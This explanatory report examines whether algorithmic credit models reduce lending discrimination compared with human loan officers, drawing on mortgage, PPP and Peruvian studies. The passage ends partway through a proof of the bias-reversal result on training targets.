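# Can algorithmic lending reduce discrimination compared with human loan officers? Bias inherited from past decisions and its correction over time

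## How lenders decide and what counts as discrimination

In algorithmic lending, a statistical model rather than a person approves or prices the loan. Fifty years ago, an American who wanted credit usually applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer with some discretion decided on the application. That discretion was a large part of what worried Congress when it passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how machine-learning models have taken over much of the work in the last twenty years, most visibly at online lenders.

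Lenders build their models from records of past loans, many of them made by people with biases, so a model may start out biased. That bias may shrink as the lender updates the model with data on which borrowers repaid and which defaulted. Whether it does depends on how the lender turns an application into a decision, and on what counts as discrimination.

### From application to repayment

In *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit pricing, Gillis describes the lender's task as predicting an outcome from inputs. The inputs include the borrower's income, credit history from bureaus such as Experian and Equifax, the size of the loan and, for a mortgage, the property. The outcome is the probability that the borrower will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed. The lender can then approve only applicants whose risk is below a cutoff, such as 10%, or it can lend more widely and charge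 riskier borrowers more. Many lenders do both.

The interest rate a lender charges depends on its estimate of the borrower's default risk. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, has no other costs, and loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults. To break even, it must charge about 5.3% to borrowers with a 5% risk of default and about 11.1% to borrowers with a 10% risk. If it mistakes a 5% risk for a 10% risk, the borrower pays nearly six percentage points too much, and the lender earns about $56 per loan on average instead of breaking even. Charging everyone the same rate wouldn't solve the problem, because safe borrowers would leave for cheaper offers and risky ones would stay.

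Months or years of payments follow, and they show how good the estimates were. They do so only for people who got the money.

Gillis explains that in traditional mortgage lending, the lender sets the lowest rate it will accept, often by sorting borrowers into broad groups, and a loan officer or broker then settles the final terms with the borrower. Officers often had reason to raise the rate because their pay depended partly on how far it exceeded the lender's minimum, until regulations from 2010 barred lenders from tying an officer's pay directly to the interest rate. It is largely unknown whether officers are judging creditworthiness or how high a rate the borrower will accept when they settle terms. Discretion over price is separate from discretion over approval, so an officer could be fair in one and unfair in the other.

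A credit score removes part of this judgment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) for Regulation B, which implements ECOA, describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To count as statistically sound, the system must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to maintain its predictive power. The regulation calls any other way of evaluating applicants a "judgmental system".

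The revalidation requirement is already a form of self-correction, but a modest one, because predictive power is an average. A score can predict well across all applicants but badly for a small group. Staff can also override a score by approving someone with a low one or refusing someone with a passing one. BankersOnline, a trade website, warns lenders that such overrides may form a pattern of discrimination.

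An automated underwriting system combines the credit score with income, debts and loan terms, checks them against the rules of the lender or of the investor who will buy the loan, and returns a recommendation. Staff still verify documents and can sometimes override the recommendation. A machine-learning model replaces most of the hand-written rules with patterns that software finds in large sets of past loans, sometimes using thousands of variables. Coots and colleagues audited a platform that made unsecured personal loans with no human involvement in approval or pricing.

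Because of these differences, a finding about scores that officers can override may not apply to a fully automated lender. An officer's errors also vary with the officer, the applicant and perhaps the day, whereas a model makes the same error about every applicant with the same data. A model's error can therefore harm many applicants, but a lender who finds it can remove it everywhere the model is used at once.

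### Dislike, belief and the law

Economists define discrimination as different treatment of otherwise identical people from different social groups (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019, *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*). They then ask where it comes from.

Taste-based discrimination, an idea from Gary Becker's 1957 work, occurs when a decision-maker dislikes a group and therefore sets a higher bar for its members. For example, a loan officer might approve white applicants with a default risk of up to 10% but Black applicants only up to 7%.

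Statistical discrimination can occur without any dislike of a group. A lender who cannot see everything about an applicant fills the gap with a belief about the average risk of the applicant's group. The belief may be accurate, as when an officer who cannot tell how secure an applicant's job is charges her more because people in her age group do default more often. But an officer might also refuse a woman he would have approved as a man because he mistakenly thinks women default more, when at his bank they default less. Lenders can even help to make a belief accurate. Kenneth Arrow described in 1973 how expectations about a group can fulfil themselves. In lending, this could happen if lenders charge a group higher rates because they expect defaults, which makes the group's instalments larger and harder to pay.

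Repayment data affect each of these kinds of discrimination differently. In principle, they can correct a mistaken belief, but not an accurate one, which new loans will only confirm. They will do little to change an officer's dislike of a group, because an officer who knowingly turns away good borrowers already has the information. A model has no dislikes, though it can absorb the effects of an officer's. The case for self-correction is therefore strongest when the original bias was a factual error.

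Even there, correction is not automatic. Bohren and colleagues point to settings where decision-makers get little or no feedback, so their wrong beliefs persist. They also cite work in which an employer who updates perfectly on evidence stays wrong because gathering it costs money. A lender that refuses everyone from a group never sees any of them repay, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decisions.

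US law classifies discrimination differently. Disparate treatment is a decision that depends on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a lender adds half a percentage point to the interest rate because the applicant is Black. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), part of the bank regulator's manual for examiners, applies the prohibition from the first enquiry to the servicing of the loan, including approval, terms and the valuation of collateral. A lender cannot defend itself by showing that its belief about a group is accurate. If it charged one race more because its members did default more often, that would be both accurate statistical discrimination and disparate treatment.

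Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group without sufficient justification. *Identifying and Addressing Redlining Risk*, a paper from the ICBA, a trade group for community banks, gives the example of a bank that will not write mortgages under $100,000. This rule shuts out people who buy cheap homes, who in many places are disproportionately members of a minority.

According to Gillis, a disparate impact case usually has three steps. First, the plaintiff identifies a specific policy and shows that it led to a worse outcome for a protected group. The lender must then give a business justification. If it does, the plaintiff can still try to show that a less discriminatory policy would have met the same goal. Coots and colleagues report that creditworthiness is the only business aim courts have accepted as a justification in lending, and that they have rejected an argument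 based on "market forces."

This doctrine matters more for algorithms than disparate treatment does, because lenders generally leave race and sex out of their models, which avoids the plainest form of disparate treatment. It still applies to housing loans under the Fair Housing Act, but the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, denies in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that ECOA authorizes it. Two organisations sued over the change in October, Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

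### Comparing applicants and comparing outcomes

The crudest measure of discrimination is the ratio of two groups' approval rates. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Regulators and lenders often use this measure, but a low ratio may reflect real differences in risk.

Researchers try to detect discrimination by comparing similar applicants. They can send lenders pairs of enquiries that differ only in the sender's name, which is chosen to suggest a particular race. They can also use regression, a statistical method, to compare approvals or interest rates among real applicants with similar incomes, credit scores and loan sizes.

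The regression can be wrong when the lender saw information that the researcher did not. If loan officers consider savings, the researcher has no data on savings, and Black applicants have less saved on average, then the part of the approval gap caused by savings will look like discrimination. A missing factor that favoured Black applicants would instead hide discrimination. This problem gets worse as lenders use more variables.

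If a lending model never receives the applicant's race, a regression that adjusts for every variable the model uses will find no effect of race, as Coots and colleagues point out. That would be true even if the model overestimated the risk of every Black applicant, because the regression tests only whether race entered the decision directly.

Outcome tests instead measure how the loans turned out. The logic comes from Becker. If members of a group must meet a higher standard to get a loan, lending to those who are approved should be unusually profitable. In the arithmetic above, the lender earned $56 a loan on the people whose risk it had overestimated. An auditor who saw that surplus in one group but not in another would have good reason to suspect the pricing. Coots and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 79,251 personal loans and found signs of relatively favourable pricing for Black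 borrowers and for men.

Researchers often know only who defaulted. A higher default rate on loans to one group does not reliably show that the lender was lenient with that group. One example involves two groups of 120 applicants and a lender who estimates every risk correctly.

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 20 |
| 6% | 20 | 60 |
| 9% | 20 | 20 |
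| 15% | 20 | 20 |

The lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, regardless of group, which results in 100 loans to each group. On average, group A will produce 4.2 defaults (1.2 from the safest borrowers, 1.2 from the middle and 1.8 from the riskiest) and group B will produce 5.8. The default rates therefore differ, at 4.2% and 5.8%, even though the lender applies the same cutoff to both groups and favours neither.

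Suppose the lender now discriminates by lowering group B's cutoff to 7% while keeping group A's at 10%. The twenty people in group B with a 9% risk are refused loans, while people in group A with the same risk still get them. The default rate among group B's borrowers falls to 4 in 80, or 5%. That is still higher than group A's 4.2%, so a researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the lender was favouring group B.

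Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A lender's cutoff determines the risk of its marginal borrowers, the riskiest people it still approves. In the discriminating case, marginal borrowers have a risk of 9% in group A and 6% in group B, which shows that the lender holds group B to a stricter standard. The average risk among approved borrowers also includes people whose risk is well below the cutoff, so it changes with the mix of people who apply.

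A profit test suffers less from this problem. If lenders compete and care only about average returns, a lender that prices each loan by its risk should earn about the same return on safe and risky borrowers. But a cautious lender wants extra return for extra risk, so a riskier group would be more profitable even without discrimination. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied did set higher target returns for riskier loans. They found that this could not explain the profit gaps, because the groups with low returns were among those for which the platform had targeted high ones. A profit test also cannot detect a lender that refuses minority applicants at random but prices the remaining loans fairly, because loans that were never made have no return.

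Approvals and repayments alone also can't show why a lender discriminated. Suppose applicants from one group have a true default risk of 8% and the usual cutoff is 10%. An officer who dislikes the group and sets its cutoff at 7% refuses them. So does an officer with no dislike who wrongly thinks their risk is 12%. Their records are identical, and Bohren and colleagues show that a researcher who assumes lenders' beliefs are accurate will attribute the second officer's mistake to prejudice. That assumption is common. In their review of discrimination research in ten journals from 1990 to 2018, 61.9% of the papers tried to separate taste-based from statistical motives, and 6.7% considered mistaken beliefs. To tell the two officers apart, a researcher has to ask them what they believe, or give them the true figures and see whether their decisions change. This gap in the research matters for whether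 lending bias corrects itself, because bias from mistaken beliefs is the kind that repayment data could correct.

### The claim in seven premises

The claim that algorithmic lending can shed the bias of past loan officers and become fairer than they were combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. Loan officers discriminate in ways that a model would not. If officers mostly follow the lender's rules, or if a model reproduces the same gaps through other variables, replacing the officers gains little.

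2. The lender trains the model on repayment, not on approvals. Training fits a model to a target, or label. An approval label records what the officer decided; a repayment label records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A model that learns from approval labels predicts the officer, bias included.

3. The lender sees repayment for enough of the disadvantaged group. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it is worst where past officers refused the most people.

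4. The lender goes on lending to that group and retrains the model on the results. A model that the lender never updates keeps its first errors, and so, in all likelihood, does one that shuts out the people whose repayments would expose them.

5. Recorded default means the same thing in each group. A default is an entry in somebody's books. If staff give one group's late payers another month and write the other group's down at once, the records will show a difference in risk that is really a difference in treatment. This is label bias.

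6. Accurate prediction is enough for fair treatment. Unlike the others, this premise is partly moral and legal. A borrower's income may be low because of discrimination at work, and a model that correctly predicts default from income carries that disadvantage into the price of the loan. Gillis finds no consensus on whether this counts as discrimination by the lender.

7. Lenders have reason to find and fix errors. Refusing good borrowers costs a lender money, but the loss appears in no account. Overcharging them, as in the $56 example, brings money in until a competitor offers those borrowers a better rate.

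Some versions of the claim don't need all seven premises. If a model discriminated less than officers from the start and never improved, premise 4 would hardly matter. If officers turned out to be fairly even-handed, premise 1 would be false, but a model that started badly could still improve with each year's repayments. Premise 5 is harder to do without. More lending can fill gaps in the records, but if the records of default are biased, more lending under the same practices only adds more biased records.

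## Comparisons of loan officers with algorithms

Premise 1 claims that loan officers discriminate and that a model doing the same job would discriminate less. Experiments give good support for the first claim. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers asked mortgage lenders for information and got fewer replies when they used a name that suggested a Black applicant. Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, cite experiments in which loan applications were identical except for the applicant's gender. Approval rates, loan sizes and demands for collateral differed by gender.

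Those experiments had no model to compare the officers with. The best comparison would randomly assign applications to officers or models. Lenders don't normally do this, so most researchers compare lenders that automate a lot with lenders that automate little. These comparisons can mislead if the two groups of lenders attract different applicants.

### Mortgage prices

To compare two groups' interest rates fairly, a researcher must separate credit risk from everything else that goes into a rate. This is easier for American mortgages that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies guarantee the mortgages against default in return for a fee, which they calculate from the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan as a share of the property's value). Two borrowers with the same score and ratio therefore cost the lender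 the same in credit risk, so if one pays a higher rate, the lender has some other reason for charging it.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this fee schedule to look for discrimination against Black and Latino borrowers. A 2019 working paper version had different results on algorithmic lenders. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2019) summarises that version, in which minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancings. On a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 4%, 7.9 basis points comes to about $9 a month. At fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, the gap on purchase loans was 5.3 basis points, a third below the overall figure.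 Face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference.

The 2022 journal version is less favourable to algorithms. On loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, Bartlett and colleagues found similar rate gaps at fintech lenders and other lenders. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps on Federal Housing Administration (FHA) mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancings from 2018 and 2019. The FHA mainly insures mortgages for people with small down payments and lower credit scores. The journal version also lowers the estimated cost to minority borrowers from $765 million a year to a little over $450 million. Its results replace those of the 2019 working paper, so the one-third advantage no longer stands for the loans on which the working paper reported it.

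Dislike of certain borrowers cannot explain the gap at fintech lenders, because an algorithm sets their prices. According to NBER, the researchers thought their results were consistent with both kinds of lender charging more where they face little competition, or charging more to borrowers who seem unlikely to compare offers. Software can identify such borrowers at least as well as a loan officer can. Repayment data would not correct this overcharging, because a lender that knew exactly how likely each borrower was to repay could still add the same markup.

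Critics of these estimates object that the interest rate is only part of what a mortgage costs. Borrowers can also pay "discount points", upfront fees that buy a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers every borrower a choice of 6% with no points or 5.75% for a fee of 1% of the loan. If 40% of white borrowers and 20% of Black borrowers pay the fee, their average rates will be 5.90% and 5.95%, a gap of five basis points even though the lender made everyone the same offer.

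Lewis-Faupel and Tenev summarise the dispute over what explains the apparent gaps between groups. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued in 2021, from data on FHA loans, that the gaps may arise because some groups pay points more often than others. David Zhang and Paul Willen argued the same year that borrowers' choices could not explain all of the gaps, because lenders also offered different groups different menus of rates and points.

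Later data suggest that points do not explain the remaining gap, but also that the gap is small. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined interest rates and upfront charges on mortgages from 2018 and 2019. After adjusting for risk and comparing borrowers at the same lender, they found that Black borrowers paid an interest rate one basis point higher than white borrowers did, and Hispanic borrowers paid two basis points more. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid slightly more upfront, by 0.02% and 0.04% of the loan, whereas buying fewer points would have reduced their upfront payments. On a $200,000 loan, the differences come to $1 or $2 a month and $40 or $80 upfront. These figures exclude any extra cost of borrowing from a more expensive lender.

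### Mortgage approvals

The same study, which Bhutta and colleagues published in final form in 2025, is mainly about loan approval. In American mortgage lending, a loan officer usually helps the borrower apply, and an underwriter in another department makes the final decision. Before that decision, the lender gets a recommendation from an automated underwriting system, usually one belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. The system is not allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood.

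Researchers can therefore compare a race-blind system's decision on an application with the decision people made on it. Bhutta and colleagues had data on nearly nine million applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from 2018 and 2019, including credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios. Lenders had only just begun to report those details to the government, and earlier researchers had mostly lacked them. In the table, a system refusal is any application that the system did not recommend for approval, and the gaps are in percentage points.

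| Applicants | Lender refusals | System refusals | Lender's gap with white applicants | Gap after adjusting for the system's recommendation | Gap after also adjusting for observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Black | 18% | 14% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 11% | 7% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 10% | 5% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The system had no data on race, but it refused Black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants because of the risk factors it used. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, against 726 for white applicants. They also wanted to borrow a larger share of the property's value and had higher debt payments relative to their income.

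The system's recommendations explain about half of the gap in lenders' denial rates between Black and white applicants. Much of the rest comes from overlays, the extra requirements that lenders add to the system's own, such as a higher minimum credit score. An overlay can lead a lender to refuse more Black applicants even if it applies to everyone. After the researchers adjusted for observed risk, income, county and lender, a gap of 2 percentage points remained. Using similarly detailed data, Alicia Munnell and others had found a gap of about 8 percentage points in Boston in the early 1990s.

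Some of the remaining 2 points may also reflect risk, because underwriters see information missing from the data, such as an applicant's cash reserves. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the system's recommendations and found an unexplained gap of 1.5 points between Black and white applicants. Because the system is race-blind, this gap must come from risk factors missing from the data. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the system's unexplained gap was close to zero, so missing risk factors explain their remaining gaps less well. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals in those groups to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify.

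The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring each one's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with a given level of observed risk. The unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third and 0.7 among the most lenient third. A lender that demanded larger cash reserves from everyone would produce this pattern without considering race. In a smaller set of lenders, the stricter ones also had fewer late payers among borrowers with similar observed risk, which suggests that their extra requirements screened out risk. But the larger gap could also arise if strict lenders leave more to their staff's judgment and staff apply it unevenly, so the test is only suggestive.

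Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at a federal bank regulator, used the same government data to ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain away the gaps. They found that a factor as closely related to approval and race as the credit score could not explain away the gap in approvals. This is compatible with the result of Bhutta and colleagues, who claim only that missing factors explain part of the remaining gap.

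On these figures, replacing underwriters with a model could close at most about a fifth of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants, even if all of the remaining 2 points were discrimination. For the 676,171 Black applicants in the data, 2 points amounts to roughly 13,500 refusals over two years. The other four-fifths of the gap comes from differences in credit scores, debts, down payments and similar factors, which replacing the underwriter would not change. Bhutta and colleagues note that these differences may themselves stem partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

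The small gap also doesn't show how underwriters would behave without a model. By 2018 they could see the system's recommendation, and lenders had been under close fair-lending supervision for decades. The researchers attribute the fall from 8 points to 2 to better compliance with the law. Automated underwriting spread over the same period and may have contributed. If it did, some of the benefit expected under premise 1 has already occurred.

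Fintech lenders did worse in this study than premise 1 implies. Their unexplained gap in approvals between Black and white applicants was 1.9 points larger than at other lenders, the opposite of Bartlett and colleagues' 2019 result on rejections. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the approval estimates in the 2022 version of that paper do not adjust for credit scores. Fintech lenders also refused more applicants of every kind, so stricter overlays may partly explain their larger gap. The study found no sign that lending online made approvals more even.

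Staff also affect applicants in ways that refusals and interest rates do not capture. In a national survey of people who had recently taken out a mortgage, 21% of all borrowers had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to have done so than similar white borrowers. If staff give some applicants less help, more of their applications will be incomplete, and the lender will record a neutral reason for refusing them.

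### Small-business loans without credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) let researchers study what happens when software processes loan paperwork. The US government created the programme in March 2020 to help small firms survive the COVID-19 pandemic, and private lenders made the loans. Every loan was for 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, at 1% interest, with a full government guarantee. Most borrowers never had to repay. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans up to $350,000 and lower percentages on larger ones. They had almost nothing to lose if a borrower failed, so they had no reason to use race to judge risk. But some lenders received hundreds of times their normal number of applications and had to choose whom to serve first.

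In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) predicted the owner's race from names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans, because the government's data seldom gave it. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans from fintech lenders, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks, which automate least. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans and more than half of the loans to Black-owned firms.

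Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender. Most of that difference has causes other than bias, and adjusting for loan size, location, industry and similar factors reduced it to 12.1 points. Processing a small loan by hand takes about as much work as processing a large one but earns a much smaller fee. At a 5% fee, the average fintech loan of $31,228 brought in about $1,560, and the average small-bank loan of $88,083 about $4,400. Automated lenders could afford to make small loans, which went disproportionately to Black-owned firms, and they could reach neighbourhoods with few bank branches.

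Those 12 points could still reflect which firms applied to which lenders. The study therefore also examined small banks that handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the programme. It compared the change in these banks' share of loans going to Black-owned firms with the change over the same weeks at similar banks that did not automate. The share at the automating banks was 4.4% before automation. Automation raised it by 6 percentage points, or by 4.3 points after adjustment for loan size and type of firm.

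The comparison closest to random assignment comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed PPP loan applications to banks and fintech lenders. Applicants could not choose their lender, and the routing was nearly random. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan at fintech lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at banks, or about 12% in relative terms. Many of the firms that banks turned down did not get a loan elsewhere. When Lendio sent their application to a bank, Black-owned firms were 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to end up with no PPP loan.

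Because repayment hardly mattered to the lenders, the authors think that any discrimination was most likely taste-based. As evidence, they found that automating a bank helped Black-owned firms more in places with more racial hostility, which they measured in six ways, including racist internet searches and tests of implicit bias. Bhutta and colleagues got a less clear result from a similar test on mortgages. Lenders' unexplained refusals of Black applicants were somewhat more common in places with more racist searches, but so were the race-blind system's, which suggests differences in risk. That explanation is weak for the first study, whose loans carried no credit risk.

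This is strong evidence that people with discretion treated Black-owned firms worse and that software reduced the harm. It is much weaker evidence about models that predict default, because the software in this programme had to read payroll documents and check identities. It did not need to estimate whether anybody would repay, so it could not make the errors that a credit model can make about a group. The rush of applications was also exceptional, and officers with more time might have behaved better. One author works for Ocrolus, which supplied some of the data and processes loan documents for lenders, and another is an unpaid contractor there.

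### Automatic approval at a Peruvian bank

A pilot in Peru tested a score designed to predict repayment. One of the country's five largest commercial banks wanted to lend to more small firms. It gave applicants a tablet test with questions about personality, intelligence and honesty from March 2012 to August 2013. Arraiz and colleagues obtained the bank's records on 1,883 applicants, about half of them women.

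Anyone who scored above a threshold automatically got an offer, and the score also set the loan's size. Below the threshold, a loan officer visited the business, looked at the owner's credit-bureau score and decided whether to lend, with more freedom over the amount. People just above and just below the threshold should be much alike, so if the gap between men and women changes abruptly there, the likely reason is the switch between automatic and human decisions. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

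| Women compared with similar men | Officer decides (below the threshold) | Score decides (above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer from the bank | about the same | about the same |
| Chance of taking a new loan within six months | 18 points lower | 3 points higher, not significant |
| Size of the loan | about 45% smaller | about 19% smaller, not significant |
| Chance of overdue debt after two years | 6 points lower | 5 points lower |

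The bank's officers offered loans to about 80% of both men and women, so a researcher with data only on approvals would have found no discrimination. But 48% of the men below the threshold took out a new loan, and the women's rate was 18 percentage points lower. Arraiz and colleagues estimate a difference in loan size of 0.61 on a logarithmic scale, which means the women's loans were about 45% smaller, not 61% as they write. They conclude that officers offered women less money and that many women then turned the offers down.

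Above the threshold, the study found no significant gap between women and men in borrowing or loan size. Automatic approval did not increase defaults. Women were less likely than men to fall behind on payments, so higher risk does not explain how the officers treated them.

The samples are small. Only 279 applicants were close enough to the threshold for the comparison of borrowing, and only 187 loans entered the comparison of loan sizes. The shift in the borrowing gap at the threshold is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The shift in loan size is not significant at all, so the score may have made no difference there. The credit-bureau data include loans from any lender, so staff at other institutions decided on some of them. The data on the bank's own loans cover only 60 loans and show no significant gap on either side of the threshold. The data also cover only the loans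 that people took, not the terms that officers offered.

The officers may not have been typical. The paper found no gender gap in the same applicants' borrowing seven to twelve months before they applied, when any loans came mostly from other lenders. It suggests that officers at this bank were new to small-business lending, and cites earlier research in which bias was concentrated among inexperienced officers. If that is right, officers also lose some of their bias with practice, and a fairer test would compare the score with experienced officers.

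Even the score may have overstated women's risk relative to men's. Men and women near the threshold had similar scores, and above it they borrowed at similar rates, yet women were about 5 percentage points less likely to have overdue debt two years later. With so few applicants, though, the true difference could be much smaller.

The tool's origins limit what the pilot can show about inherited bias. Its developer, the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, built the version used in Peru from 920 tests in Africa, looking for traits that distinguished borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and owners of profitable businesses from owners of less profitable ones. The tool had no access to the Peruvian bank's past decisions, so it could not have reproduced the habits of the bank's officers. A model trained on the bank's own records might have done worse.

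### People who use a model's advice

American mortgage underwriters can overrule the system in either direction, whereas in Peru the officer had no say over applicants who passed the threshold. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the system had recommended and approved about 40% of those it had not. Many of these overrides have ordinary causes, such as an appraisal below the house's price or a good explanation for an old missed payment. But among applicants with the same observed risk, Black applicants were 1.8 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be turned down despite a favourable recommendation, and 3 percentage points less likely to get a loan after an unfavourable one.

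If lenders had always followed the system, the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants would have narrowed only from 9.1 percentage points to 8.5. The refusal rate would have fallen from 18% to 14% for Black applicants and from 8% to 5% for white applicants, assuming that every recommended loan passed the final checks. The gap would have changed so little partly because ending overrides would remove underwriters' leniency as well as their bias. Underwriters approved some applicants whom the system refused. They did so slightly less often for Black applicants, but Black applicants still benefited as a group because they made up a disproportionate share of those refused.

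Better predictions can even make an officer's bias more harmful. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, shows this with a simple mathematical model. The lender has a tool that predicts each applicant's risk of default. Its predictions contain random errors, but they are right on average for every group. A loan officer sees the prediction and the applicant's race, adds a fixed amount to the risk of minority applicants and refuses anyone whose total is above a cutoff:

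officer's score = true risk + random error + bias (zero for white applicants)

The bias can represent dislike or a mistaken belief. Suppose the cutoff is a predicted risk of 10% and the officer adds 3 percentage points for minority applicants. Minority applicants then qualify only if their predicted risk is 7% or less before the addition, while white applicants qualify at 10% or less. The bias most directly harms minority applicants with a true risk between 7% and 10%, who would get a loan if they were white and the prediction were exact.

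An imprecise tool protects some of these applicants by accident. It will sometimes predict 6% for a person whose true risk is 8%, and the officer will then approve the loan. A more precise tool makes such errors less often. The next table gives the chance of approval when prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (the imprecise tool) or 1 point (the precise tool).

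| True risk of default | Imprecise tool, minority applicant | Imprecise tool, white applicant | Precise tool, minority applicant | Precise tool, white applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 8% | 40% | 69% | 16% | 98% |
| 13% | 7% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

For applicants with an 8% risk, the gap between the groups grows from 29 points to 82. For safer and riskier applicants, it almost disappears because a precise prediction puts them on the same side of both cutoffs. The overall effect therefore depends on how many people have risks near the cutoffs. If each group has equal numbers at the three levels of risk, the average gap rises from 22 points to 28. If 60% of each group have a 5% risk and 20% are at each of the two higher levels, it falls from 21 points to 18.

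Khan offers no data from real lenders, so how often this happens is unknown. The argument also does not apply to a lender that lets the model decide alone. It does show how an auditor who finds more discrimination after a lender adopts a model could mistakenly blame the model. If the model's predictions were already unbiased, correcting them would achieve nothing, and the lender would need to limit the officer's discretion instead.

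Khan also assumes that the officer's bias stays the same, which is more realistic for the first months after a lender adopts a model than for later years. An officer with a mistaken belief about minority applicants could learn over time from those who repay their loans. But the precise tool leaves the officer with less to learn from. In the example, the officer approves 16 of every 100 minority applicants with an 8% risk, down from 40 with the imprecise tool.

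## Training on past approvals or on repayment

Premise 2 is that the lender trains its model on repayment, not on approvals. With the same records, an officer's bias against a group can lower the group's scores under one training target and raise them under another. The common saying "bias in, bias out" leaves out the choice of target and implies that biased records must produce a biased model.

### Three models from the same records

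Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same loan, and their applications look alike on paper. In each group, half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have an 85% chance. The files don't show which half an applicant belongs to, but the loan officer can tell from the interview. He lends to anyone in group A with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but requires at least 90% from group B. He therefore approves everyone in A and only the safer half of B.

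The lender now wants to replace the loan officer with a model that uses the file and the applicant's group. The simplest choice is to train it on past approvals, because the lender has a decision for every application on the day it is made, whereas repayment takes years. The officer approved all of A and half of B, so the model scores A at 100% and B at 50%.

The lender could also predict repayment but count everyone the officer refused as a non-payer. Group A then scores 90%, because 900 of its 1,000 applicants repaid. Group B scores 47.5%, because only 500 of its 1,000 applicants got a loan and 475 of them repaid. Finally, the lender could predict repayment and train only on approved loans. Group B then scores 95%, because 475 of its 500 borrowers repaid.

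| What the model predicts | Records it uses | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the officer | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, with refused applicants counted as non-payers | All applicants | 90% | 47.5% |
| Repayment | Approved loans | 90% | 95% |
| True average chance of repayment | – | 90% | 90% |

The model trained on approved loans is also wrong about group B, but it overestimates the group's repayment rate. On the one-year loans of $1,000 in the earlier break-even example, a lender that trusts the 95% estimate will charge group B 5.3% interest instead of 11.1% and lose about $53 per loan on average. These losses expose the error, and new loans provide the data to correct it. Once the lender approves all group B applicants, 900 of every 1,000 repay, and a model trained on the new loans scores both groups at 90%.

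The approval model gets no such correction. If the lender approves only applicants who score above 60%, it refuses all of group B, and the group's approval rate is even lower in the next set of records.

### Bias reversal

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved a general result that they call bias reversal, and the 95% score is an example of it. Their main theorem concerns police searches, and a corollary extends it to decisions such as lending, where bias against a group produces fewer records about it. When a model is trained on the loans an officer approved, greater bias by the officer against a group either raises the repayment the model predicts for that group or leaves it unchanged. Predictions for the other group stay the same. A lender with a fixed cutoff will therefore approve at least as many people from the disfavoured group as it would if the officer had been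 less biased.

The proof is short. Take the people in group B who have the same file, and call their average chance of repayment m. Each person's own chance differs from m by an amount u, which the officer can see and the file does not contain. The officer approves people whose chance is at least c, but adds t to that bar for group B, where t measures his bias. He therefore approves a person from group B when

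m + u ≥ c + t, which is the same as u ≥ c + t − m.

The average repayment among the people he approves is

m + (the average of u among people with u ≥ c + t − m).

The bias t affects only the cutoff. When t rises, the officer drops the approved people with the lowest u, so the average u of those who remain rises or stays the same. For group A, t is zero, so nothing changes.

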